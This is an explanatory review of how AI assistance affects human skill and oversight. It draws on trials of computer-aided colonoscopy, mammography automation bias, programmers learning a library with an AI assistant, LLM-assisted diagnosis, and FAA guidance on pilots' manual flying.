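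A before-and-after study like the Polish one could detect the first doctor's ten-point fall but not the second doctor's shortfall. The second doctor's unaided rate might have risen from 15% early in training to 25% now, which would look like progress. Researchers could detect the ten-point shortfall only by comparing that doctor with similar trainees who had learned without CADe. The Norwegian trial had no such group, so it could not show whether its inexperienced doctors would have learned more without the software.

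AI can also keep experienced people from learning new skills. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that even a clinician with long general experience may know little about a particular kind of case. If AI supplies the answer whenever such a case comes up, the clinician may never learn to handle it alone.

### An hour with an unfamiliar programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested people in roughly the position of trainees who start with AI. They recruited 52 software engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. The engineers had no skill with Trio to lose, so any difference between groups afterwards would be a difference in learning.

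The researchers gave an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of the engineers. Everyone had written instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks. The assistant, which ran on GPT-4o, had access to the engineer's code and could write a complete, correct solution on request. The engineers then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others, a gap of 17 percentage points. The paper reports a smaller difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. By the standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 27 percentage points, so AI probably reduced learning, but how much is very uncertain. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance (p = .39).

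The quiz covered concepts, reading code and debugging (finding and diagnosing errors). The gap was largest for debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because engineers without AI had more errors to fix, typically three, compared with one in the AI group. Many of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so fixing them taught the engineers ideas that the quiz later tested.

Debugging matters most for oversight because an engineer who can't tell that a program is wrong may approve it, whereas one who has forgotten how to write a command can look it up. Bainbridge's first premise applies to learning because an assistant that prevents most errors also removes the practice people need to find the rest.

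The debugging result is less certain than the overall one. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, and with 26 people in each group, the debugging gap could have been the largest by chance. People answering a debugging question also know that there is an error to find, whereas an overseer first has to suspect one.

#### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the engineers at work and sorted 24 of those in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

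| Use of the assistant | Engineers | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

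The 12 engineers in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The other 12 averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the engineers without AI. This suggests that people can use an assistant and still learn, but it doesn't prove that asking for explanations helps them learn, because the engineers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more capable or more interested.

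*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a larger trial with the opposite overall result. Contractor and Reyes gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant, then tested everyone under supervision without it. Access to the assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had used the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it. These participants had also chosen how to use the assistant, so the trial is good evidence that AI can help people learn, but weaker evidence about why.

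Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for the same two kinds of use over a longer period. The study followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site that doesn't enforce any restriction on AI. Yao inferred AI use from signs such as more solutions accepted at the first attempt and fewer quick retries to fix errors, but a programmer who had simply improved would also get more solutions right the first time. The results were consistent with the idea that AI-free tests admit people who used AI alongside practice and exclude those who used it instead of practice.

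#### What one session leaves open

The engineers took the quiz minutes after finishing the tasks, so it measured only what they learned in their first hour with Trio. The AI group might have caught up as soon as they had to fix a program themselves, or they might have fallen further behind with each new task. All the engineers also had less reason to learn than they would at work, because Shen and Tamkin paid everyone a flat $150 and told them to work as fast as possible.

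Anthropic describes the engineers as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. The trial therefore shows that AI can make it harder for working engineers to learn a new tool. It did not test whether AI prevents beginners from becoming competent engineers, which would take months or years. The headline of The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, that juniors who use AI "never learn to debug", goes well beyond the evidence.

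Shen and Tamkin tested only a chat assistant, but they expect people to learn even less with AI agents, which do more of the programming themselves.

### Trainee endoscopists

The ENDOAID-TRAIN trial (Lau, Ho and colleagues, 2023, *Effect of real-time computer-aided polyp detection system (ENDO-AID) on adenoma detection*) tested computer-aided polyp detection (CADe) with 22 trainees in Hong Kong who had each done fewer than 500 colonoscopies. The trainees found at least one adenoma in 57.5% of the 386 patients examined with CADe and 44.5% of the 380 examined without it. They found more small adenomas with the software but no more advanced ones. They also removed growths that turned out to be harmless from 52.1% of patients with the software, compared with 35.0% without it, so some may have accepted its suggestions too readily.

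| Trainees' experience | ADR with CADe | ADR without CADe |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 colonoscopies | 60.0% | 41.9% |
| 200 to 500 colonoscopies | 56.5% | 45.5% |

With CADe, the beginners did at least as well as the more experienced trainees. A supervisor who saw only those results could not have told which trainees would do better without CADe.

The trial did not test what trainees learned from CADe. Lau and colleagues randomly assigned patients, not trainees, to the two methods, so there was no separate group of trainees who learned without the software. If a trainee learned from CADe or came to depend on it, that would have affected their unaided examinations too. The trials pooled in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* also compared colonoscopy with and without CADe, so they measured how much the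 software helped during the examination.

The Hong Kong trial does suggest that CADe could teach trainees by marking polyps they would otherwise miss. Going by the difference in ADR, the trainees would have found adenomas in about 50 more of the 380 patients they examined without CADe if they had used it. Yet their supervisors, who were in the room or next door, reported only one missed polyp in that group, so trainees evidently get little feedback on what they miss.

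Orzeszko and colleagues compared six endoscopists at one Polish centre, three who had trained with CADe and three who had trained without it. Each had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers reviewed the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor performed without AI after training. The ADR was 35.5% for the doctors who had trained with CADe and 30.3% for the others. The first group also found sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss, in more of their patients (12.5%, compared with 7.1%).

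Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the trainees learned to look carefully by using CADe, and that even its false alarms helped because the trainees had to check them. The doctors who had trained with CADe spent longer withdrawing the tube, typically nine minutes instead of eight, although withdrawal times were missing for 38% of patients.

This is the opposite of never-skilling, but the evidence is much weaker than a sample of 6,000 patients would suggest. The reported confidence interval for the difference in ADR, 2.9 to 7.6 points, does not account for differences between individual doctors. Orzeszko and colleagues cite a range of 14% to 36% among trainees, so a five-point difference between two groups of three could easily depend on who was in each group. The doctors were not randomly assigned, and there was no record of their ADRs during training. Even if all three doctors in one group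 had outperformed all three in the other, that would happen by chance one time in ten.

A convincing trial would randomly assign the trainees themselves to train with or without AI. If trainees' true adenoma detection rates have a standard deviation of about six percentage points, the trial would need roughly 30 trainees per group, each performing 200 colonoscopies without AI after training, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

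### Radiology residents and medical students

Some radiology studies have found that people perform better after training with AI. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 residents (doctors in specialist training) learned a standard system for assessing breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with computer-aided diagnosis averaged 52 on a test afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who taught themselves. The software seems to have been nearly as good as a teacher, but a trial of 12 residents in three groups is too small to show that the two were equivalent. The review does not specify whether the residents took the test without the software.

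*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes two studies of medical students who learned to read X-rays with AI. In one, by Cheng and colleagues, students became better at identifying hip fractures, especially those who started with low scores. In the other, by Dao and colleagues, students who used AI did not read chest X-rays significantly better than a control group. The difference may be due to the amount of practice, since the first group trained on 100 cases and the second on 15. Chest X-rays also involve many possible findings, and the AI was less accurate on them.

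In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight radiology residents scored the severity of COVID-19 in chest X-rays, with and without an AI that generally outperformed the average radiologist. With the AI, their scores were more accurate and agreed better with one another. But the study did not test whether the residents later scored X-rays better on their own, so "upskilling" here means better performance with help, which is not evidence of learning.

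Savardi and colleagues also looked at how residents responded to serious AI errors, which they defined as total scores more than two points off on an 18-point scale. They concluded that the residents could resist such errors. Eight residents are too few to show how common that ability is.

In a randomised trial of 111 people, misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations gave no significant benefit over having none (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*). An AI that is usually right could therefore still do these students more harm than good.

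The trial shows that the students were vulnerable to wrong explanations, but not that AI had prevented them from learning. They were early in their studies and might have been just as vulnerable if they had never used AI. The trial also does not show that they went on to repeat the AI's errors in their own reasoning. Educators call this third possible harm mis-skilling, which *AI In Dental Education* defines as learning incorrect reasoning by accepting an AI's mistakes or biases.

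### The dispute among medical educators

Educators who worry about never-skilling believe that trainees learn to reason by struggling to list the possible diagnoses, decide which facts matter and find out where they went wrong. An AI that supplies the list at once may give them the right answer without that practice. *Generative AI in psychiatric education* reports that educators see learners increasingly turning to AI answers instead of working through difficult cases, but it does not compare those learners' unaided reasoning with that of earlier students.

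*Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes that trainees should perhaps not have access to clinical AI until they have basic competence. This proposal is based mainly on theories of learning and on experiments outside medical training, such as the one with engineers. The Next Web reports that researchers who wrote about never-skilling in *Nature Medicine* acknowledged that there was no direct evidence of it from medical training.

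Other educators expect AI to teach trainees. A good assistant can explain a case at any hour, give immediate feedback and let a trainee practise on far more examples than a supervisor has time to discuss. These educators can cite Orzeszko's study of six endoscopists, the ultrasound trial and the study of students who learned to identify hip fractures. This evidence bears more directly on clinical training, but the studies were small and covered narrow tasks. *From de-skilling to up-skilling*, an optimistic opinion paper, also accepts that relying too much on AI may be especially harmful early in a doctor's career.

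The two sides disagree more about how trainees will use AI than about what it can do. A researcher interviewed by the medical publisher JMIR described de-skilling when AI replaces mental effort and "sparks of potential upskilling" when AI demands it. The results of Shen and Tamkin and of Contractor and Reyes fit this distinction. Early access could help trainees if they mostly ask for explanations and test themselves. But many will probably ask for the answer if they are tired, short of time and rewarded for finishing quickly.

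Research on teaching does not clearly favour keeping AI from beginners. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* discusses the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps a novice becomes redundant or disruptive once the learner knows more. If AI works like good guidance, beginners should benefit most from it and need it less as they improve. *Flight rules for clinical AI* proposes the opposite, giving trainees more access as they gain skill. That approach makes more sense if AI mainly gives trainees the answer, because beginners would then have the most practice to lose.

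Trainee endoscopists can ask a chatbot to explain a diagnosis or hold back the answer, but they have less control over computer-aided detection (CADe), which marks a suspected polyp at once. In Troya's video experiment, CADe was typically much faster than viewers working without it, so a trainee using such a system will often see the mark before having a chance to find the polyp alone.

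## Whether expertise lets an overseer catch the machine's errors

Losing a skill, or never learning it, matters most if the overseer needs that skill to catch the machine's errors. Bainbridge's third premise is that overseers do need it. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving doctors wrong AI advice, or by choosing cases that the AI got wrong. More experienced doctors usually did better, but many still accepted the errors, including some they could have caught working alone.

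### Unaided work, wrong suggestions and missing ones

An endoscopist who uses computer-aided detection (CADe) needs to be able to find adenomas unaided, reject the software's wrong suggestions, and notice adenomas the software has missed. A doctor can be good at one of these and bad at another. For example, a doctor who finds most adenomas alone might still remove a harmless growth because the software put a frame around it, and one who easily dismisses false frames might stop searching properly when no frame appears.

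The adenoma detection rate (ADR) without AI measures only how well doctors find adenomas unaided. With the software off, there are no frames around suspected growths for doctors to reject, and the absence of a frame cannot reassure them. The ADR also ignores false alarms, since a doctor who removes ten harmless growths can have the same rate as one who removes none. Finally, it covers all adenomas, but the software would probably have marked most of them, and patients examined with CADe depend on the doctor to find the rest.

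So even if AI caused the fall in Poland, the doctors may not have got worse at correcting the software. And the steadier results in Norway and Japan don't show that doctors there still catch its errors.

### Mammogram readers with wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct rating:

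| Radiologists | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated five or six of the 12 mammograms correctly, and the inexperienced ones rated two or three correctly. A hospital that saw only how its radiologists performed with correct suggestions would not know which of them could catch an error.

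The radiologists did not simply copy the AI, because every group gave a wrong rating to about a fifth of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion. The very experienced radiologists departed from 18% of the correct suggestions and at least 46% of the wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. The inexperienced departed from 20% of the correct suggestions and at least 20% of the wrong ones. (The true figures for wrong suggestions may be higher, since a radiologist could reject one and still choose another wrong rating.)

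Sánchez points out that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors than the one in this experiment, and that no patient depended on the ratings. The experiment therefore can't show how often AI misleads radiologists in practice. But people who frequently see errors have more reason to become suspicious, so the experiment may not exaggerate how radiologists respond to each error. A more serious limitation is that the radiologists never rated the mammograms without a suggestion. If the 12 with wrong suggestions were also harder to read, the radiologists would have been less accurate on them even without the suggestions.

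*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* reports an experiment in which the most experienced readers were not swayed by the AI's false alarms. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. For scans where the AI gave a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 with the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. There were probably only three readers at each level, so this is weak evidence that experts in general are immune to such errors.

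Experts may have done better here because the errors were easier to check. A reader can inspect the marked spot on an artery, whereas a BI-RADS rating is a judgement about the whole examination. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong output more often.

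### Physicians trained to question AI

General training in AI does not seem to be enough to protect doctors from wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

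| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages appear to cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of each error. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the whole 14-point gap in accuracy came from the other three. On those, the physicians who received wrong advice would have been right about 62% of the time, compared with about 90% for those who received correct advice.

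All the physicians in the trial took the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped. They also all had AI advice, so part of the gap may be the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. Other research does suggest harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made people significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

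People may be bad at resisting wrong advice, whoever gives it. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same incorrect advice from either a supposed AI or a supposed human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

Good judgement is also not enough if an overseer is unwilling to act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes an experiment in which doctors training in breast imaging saw wrong AI estimates of a patient's risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had put in the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. Casner's pilots behaved somewhat similarly when they noticed an instrument fault but kept following the false reading.

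### Cancers that the AI left unmarked

A wrong suggestion at least gives the overseer something to examine. When the machine misses something, the overseer has to find it without a prompt. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this with ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, then examined the same ones six weeks later with a commercial AI system, while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers chose the mammograms so that the AI would make many errors:

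| Mammograms | Number | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 26 | Marked it |
| Cancer | 14 | Missed it |
| No cancer | 14 | Marked something anyway |
| No cancer | 6 | Marked nothing |

The median reader found 71% of the 14 cancers that the AI missed (about ten) when reading without AI, but 39% (between five and six) when reading with it. This is the clearest evidence that expertise does not guarantee good oversight, because six weeks earlier the same readers had found many of the cancers they missed with AI.

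The mammogram readers had not lost their skill. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, they had only limited experience of working with AI, so long dependence on it is also an unlikely explanation. Their behaviour fits automation bias, because they seem to have treated the lack of a mark from the AI as evidence that there was no cancer.

On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' eyes came to rest 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it, about 6% less often. Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort. The change is small compared with the drop in cancers found, so readers may also have looked at some suspicious areas and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

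The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect from the one in Dratsch's experiment. Readers correctly cleared 21% of the 14 falsely marked mammograms when they worked alone and 39% when they saw the marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers flagged without AI but only two flagged with it, even though the software had marked three places on the images. The marks had low suspicion scores (35, 35 and 10 out of 100), which may have reassured the readers.

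A general reluctance to flag anything could also explain the result, because with AI the readers flagged fewer of the normal mammograms as well as fewer of the missed cancers. All the readers did the round with AI second, so they might have become more cautious about raising false alarms for reasons unrelated to the AI. The drop was larger for the cancers (32 points) than for the normal mammograms (18 points), which suggests that the missing marks mattered too. A trial that gave half the readers the AI round first would help settle this.

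### How much protection experience gives

Experience protected readers against false alarms partly in Dratsch's experiment and completely in the small aneurysm study. In Taib's study, readers with 14 years of practice were still prone to missing cancers that the AI had missed. All the readers were experienced, so the results can't show whether novices would have missed even more. Bainbridge's premise therefore seems partly right. An overseer without the skill will probably catch few errors that take skill to recognise, but a skilled overseer may not use that skill.

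Comparing novices with experts is also an imperfect way to predict the effects of deskilling. Nobody in these experiments had a measured loss of skill, and an expert whose unaided detection has declined slightly is still very different from a novice and may keep the confidence to disagree with a machine.

The results in real screening are much more reassuring. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by two readers, the standard method. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 by the standard method. If readers had relied on the AI so heavily that they missed many cancers it had not marked, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Readers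 may still have missed some cancers because of the AI, but its benefits at least offset those misses.

### Lesions that both the doctor and the AI miss

A calculation shows how much a loss of skill could matter while the AI is on. Suppose that patients have 1,000 lesions in total, the AI misses 100 of them, and the doctor accepts all of the AI's correct marks. If the doctor finds half of the lesions the AI missed, 50 go undetected, or 5% of the total. If the doctor's skill fades and they find only 40% of those lesions, 60 go undetected, or 6% of the total.

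In general, the share of lesions that patients are left with is

share missed by both = share the AI misses × (1 − share of those that the doctor finds).

Now suppose that the doctor looks only where the AI points. They find none of the 100 lesions that it missed, however skilled they are, so retained skill adds nothing. The same happens if the doctor searches everywhere but finds the same lesions hard to see as the AI does:

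| Doctor | Finds, of the 100 the AI missed | Missed by both, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches everywhere, full skill | 50 | 50 (5%) |
| Searches everywhere, weaker skill | 40 | 60 (6%) |
| Looks only where the AI points, any skill | 0 | 100 (10%) |
| Searches everywhere but misses the same lesions as the AI | 0 | 100 (10%) |

In this example, the doctor misses ten more lesions if their skill fades and 50 more if they stop searching. Taib's results suggest roughly where real readers might fall between these extremes. If an AI missed 10% of cancers and readers found 71% of those, as they did when working alone, the AI and the readers would both miss 2.9% of all cancers. If readers found 39%, both would miss 6.1%. These figures are only illustrations, since Taib and colleagues picked the cancers because the AI had missed them, and cancers that an AI misses in ordinary screening might be easier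 or harder to find.

Overlap between the doctor's errors and the AI's can matter more than the doctor's overall skill. Suppose one doctor working alone finds 900 of the 1,000 lesions, the same 900 that the AI marks. A weaker doctor working alone finds only 600, but these include 50 that the AI misses. Together, the weaker doctor and the AI miss 50 lesions, while the stronger doctor and the AI miss 100. This could happen if, for example, the stronger doctor and the AI both tended to miss flat, pale growths and the weaker doctor was good at spotting them.

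A fall in unaided detection therefore doesn't determine how many lesions go undetected when the AI is on. Suppose that a doctor who used to find 750 of the 1,000 lesions alone now finds 710. If the AI marks all 40 of the newly missed lesions, nothing changes for patients examined with it. If the AI misses all 40, the doctor finds only ten of the 100 lesions that the AI misses, down from 50, and the number that both miss rises from 50 to 90. The ADR would be the same in either case.

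While the AI is on, even a doctor who has stopped searching may do better than one working alone. In this example, a doctor who only checks the AI's marks misses 100 lesions, while a fully skilled doctor without the AI misses 250. The calculation assumes that the doctor brings the whole bowel wall into view. If the doctor became careless about this, the software would miss more lesions too.

### Overseers who are less accurate than the machine

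In these examples the doctor can always add something by searching, but it is harder to see what an overseer can add when the machine gives a complete answer and is usually better at the task. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses patients step by step, with several AI agents acting as a panel of doctors. In simulations of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system gave the correct diagnosis 83% of the time, while general physicians with reference materials were right in 36% of such cases.

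Park (2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, reports that the gap was smaller in more ordinary emergency cases, at 80% for the system and 47% for the physicians. Park also relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that the comparison left out the specialists or teams of doctors who would normally handle the hardest cases. Hospitals might therefore have better overseers than the 36% suggests.

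A doctor who is right much less often than the system can still improve on its results, but only if two conditions hold. The doctor must be right in some cases where the system is wrong, and must know when to object. Suppose that the doctor's errors are independent of the system's. In 100 of the very hard cases, the results would be roughly as follows:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
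| System right | 30 | 53 |
| System wrong | 6 | 11 |

A doctor who overruled the system only in the six cases where they were right and it was wrong would raise the number of correct diagnoses from 83 to 89. A doctor who overruled it every time they disagreed would lower the number to 36. Even a fairly selective doctor, who overruled it in four of those six cases and in only six of the 53 where it was right and they were wrong, would gain four correct diagnoses but lose six.

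To do more good than harm, the doctor would have to be about nine times as likely to object in one of the six cases as in one of the 53. For the emergency cases, the same calculation gives between four and five times. Dratsch's very experienced radiologists were at least two and a half times as likely to depart from a wrong suggestion as from a correct one. Their task was different and the ratios are not quite equivalent, but the comparison suggests that the required judgement is hard to achieve.

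The doctor's and the system's errors are unlikely to be completely independent. The doctor could help in fewer than six cases, and possibly none, if both find the same cases hard, but in as many as 17 if they have different weaknesses. Accuracy figures alone can't show which is true. A doctor will probably find it easier to know when to object if they have information the system lacks, such as a symptom nobody entered in the patient's record.

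How accurately a doctor diagnoses unaided may also be a poor measure of how well they can judge someone else's diagnosis. A physician who would never have thought of a rare disease might still recognise that it explains the symptoms, or order a test that rules it out. Sánchez is less optimistic, and offers the untested hypothesis that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. In mammography and colonoscopy, by contrast, the doctor can easily inspect the marked area. If the hypothesis is right, doctors will need to keep much of their diagnostic skill to supervise systems that suggest diagnoses, although even full skill may not be enough for the hardest cases.

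Doctors do not necessarily benefit from access to a more accurate AI. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through complex written cases with or without GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues did not test the reasons for this result, but they propose that some physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or may not have known how to question the model effectively.

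A warning to be more sceptical of AI could make overseers reject more good advice, which is the opposite problem to automation bias. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a paper by radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, discusses both problems. It reports that recent studies cast doubt on the idea that people and AI will catch each other's errors.

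Some errors are also very hard to recognise from individual cases, however skilled the overseer is. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, software that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians had been using it without knowing this, because they saw one alert at a time and measuring the error rate required records from thousands of patients. A doctor excellent at diagnosing sepsis could catch some of the missed episodes, but could not have reliably estimated the failure rate from their own patients.

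### Error-catching before and after long use of AI

To fully test Bainbridge's premise, researchers would need to know whether people get worse at catching a machine's errors after working with it for a long time. Sánchez searched four medical databases up to August 2026, and no study in the review measured how well people caught errors both before and after long use.

Such a study may still exist, because Sánchez selected the studies alone, did not aim to be exhaustive, and did not search preprint servers or several other large databases. The review's main evidence does not include the Japanese colonoscopy study, for example. But the Japanese and Norwegian studies did not measure error-catching either, and Gan and Gan noted the same gap.

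As they gain experience, overseers who rarely meet an error might trust the software more and search less, or they might learn where it tends to fail and pay more attention there. The readers in Taib's study had little experience with AI, so their results describe people near the start of this process. In an editorial on the study, quoted by AuntMinnie, the radiologists Nooshin Abbasi and Catherine Giess call for research on how the relationship changes as radiologists gain experience with these tools.

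A direct test could use a set of images like Taib's, in which the researchers know what the AI will miss or mark wrongly. Readers would examine one set before their clinic introduced the AI and another of equal difficulty a year later. Each time, they would examine half the images with the AI on and half with it off, in random order. Readers at clinics without AI would do the same for comparison.

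If the readers at clinics with AI became worse at finding the cancers that the AI missed, even when the AI was switched off, they would probably have lost skill or started searching less carefully in general. If they became worse only when it was switched on, they would have come to rely more on its marks without losing the ability to work alone. A study that measured only unaided detection would miss this reliance.

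## Practising without the machine and other ways to keep skill

The most direct way to keep a skill is to use it. Aviation regulators advise pilots to switch off automation from time to time, and some doctors have proposed the same for colonoscopy. But each session without the machine takes time or adds some risk, and it preserves only the skills the person practises.

### Flying by hand on ordinary flights

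In *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a safety alert to airlines, the US Federal Aviation Administration reported an increase in manual handling errors. It warned that pilots who use automatic systems continuously could become slower to recover an aircraft from trouble, and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when workload is low.

The FAA went further in *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), recommending that airlines encourage pilots to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals at least periodically, and possibly entire flights, sometimes with the flight director and autothrottle off. It said the captain should decide when this is sensible, considering the weather, the traffic and the crew's experience. It advised against blanket rules, such as a ban on hand-flying at night, and against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. Pilots with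 more recent practice fly more precisely, but the studies that found this compared different pilots and can't show how many hours anyone needs.

Airlines do not have to follow this advice, but US rules require some hand-flying in training. By 2017 the FAA had expanded the required training to include slow flight, loss of reliable airspeed, instrument departures and arrivals, recovery from extreme attitudes, stalls and bounced landings. The crew of Air France 447 faced two of these, unreliable airspeed and a stall.

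Hand-flying does not exercise every skill that automation takes over. Casner and colleagues think pilots who only follow the flight director's commands probably don't keep their instrument scanning sharp, so they recommend some raw-data practice. Even on raw data, pilots get no practice at navigating if the flight management computer is still handling the route. Navigation and fault-finding were the weaker skills in the Memphis study. A rationale for the manual-flying advice on the FAA's safety website cites that study as concluding that cognitive skills "erode quickly if not practiced", but the study did not measure how quickly anyone lost them.

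The FAA's 2022 guidance puts more emphasis on cognitive skills. It links errors in manual flying during abnormal events to weak cognitive skills, and suggests exercises that require both manual and cognitive skills. In one, the pilot hand-flies a visual approach from 20 miles out without flight directors, autothrust or guidance from air traffic control, and so has to plan the descent as well as fly it.

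It is unclear how many airlines follow the advice. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of training managers and chief pilots at 23 airlines. Most respondents favoured practising on ordinary flights, but some said that many airlines discourage or prohibit it. They also said that some pilots avoid hand-flying because a small deviation might show up in the airline's flight data, and that less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones. Respondents at seven of the airlines (about 30%) admitted to limited knowledge of how well their pilots fly by hand.

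A sample of so few airlines can show that these obstacles exist, but not how common they are. In *Agency Information Collection Activities*, the FAA proposed a survey of how US operators had responded to the 2017 alert.

### Surprises in the simulator

Simulators let pilots practise emergencies that would be too dangerous with passengers on board. They matter most for long-haul pilots, who land so rarely.

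A pilot can do well in a familiar exercise without being ready for the emergency it represents. Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots emergencies in the form that pilots practise in training, and all 18 responded correctly. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar forms, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors (*The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, 2013; summarised by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?*, 2015).

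In a drill, pilots know what is about to fail and when, so they only have to recall the response. On a real flight they first have to recognise the problem, which Geven described as a skill that people need to learn. Airlines were advised to vary the drills and sometimes surprise pilots.

The unfamiliar versions may also just have been harder, in which case better training might not have prevented all the errors. But an experiment in the Netherlands suggests that varied practice helps. Twenty airline pilots spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft. Half knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times in a row. The others knew only that something would go wrong, and the type of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing.

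All 20 pilots then faced a surprise test that combined the failures in a new way. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the other ten. The researchers assigned most of the pilots at random, so this evidence is stronger than the evidence for most remedies. But they held the test soon after the practice, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would last until the next training session.

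Practice of this kind may also help with the shock of an emergency. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* reports that pilots who were more startled in simulated events processed information more slowly. The FAA's 2022 guidance recommends unexpected scenarios because pilots know the standard exercises so well that these may not measure their true skill.

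Sunjoo Advani, who presented the airline survey, thinks simulators can't fully replace practice in the air because they are forgiving and lack real weather, traffic and fatigue. These limits matter less for navigation and fault-finding. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain those skills. Such simulators are presumably much cheaper to run than a full cockpit replica.

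### Watching the automation more actively

Active monitoring would exercise cognitive skills on every flight without switching off the automation. A pilot who works out where the aircraft should be and then checks the computer against that estimate is practising navigation. Casner and colleagues suggest active monitoring as an alternative to extra practice sessions. The FAA gave airlines guidance on the monitoring pilot's duties in *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017).

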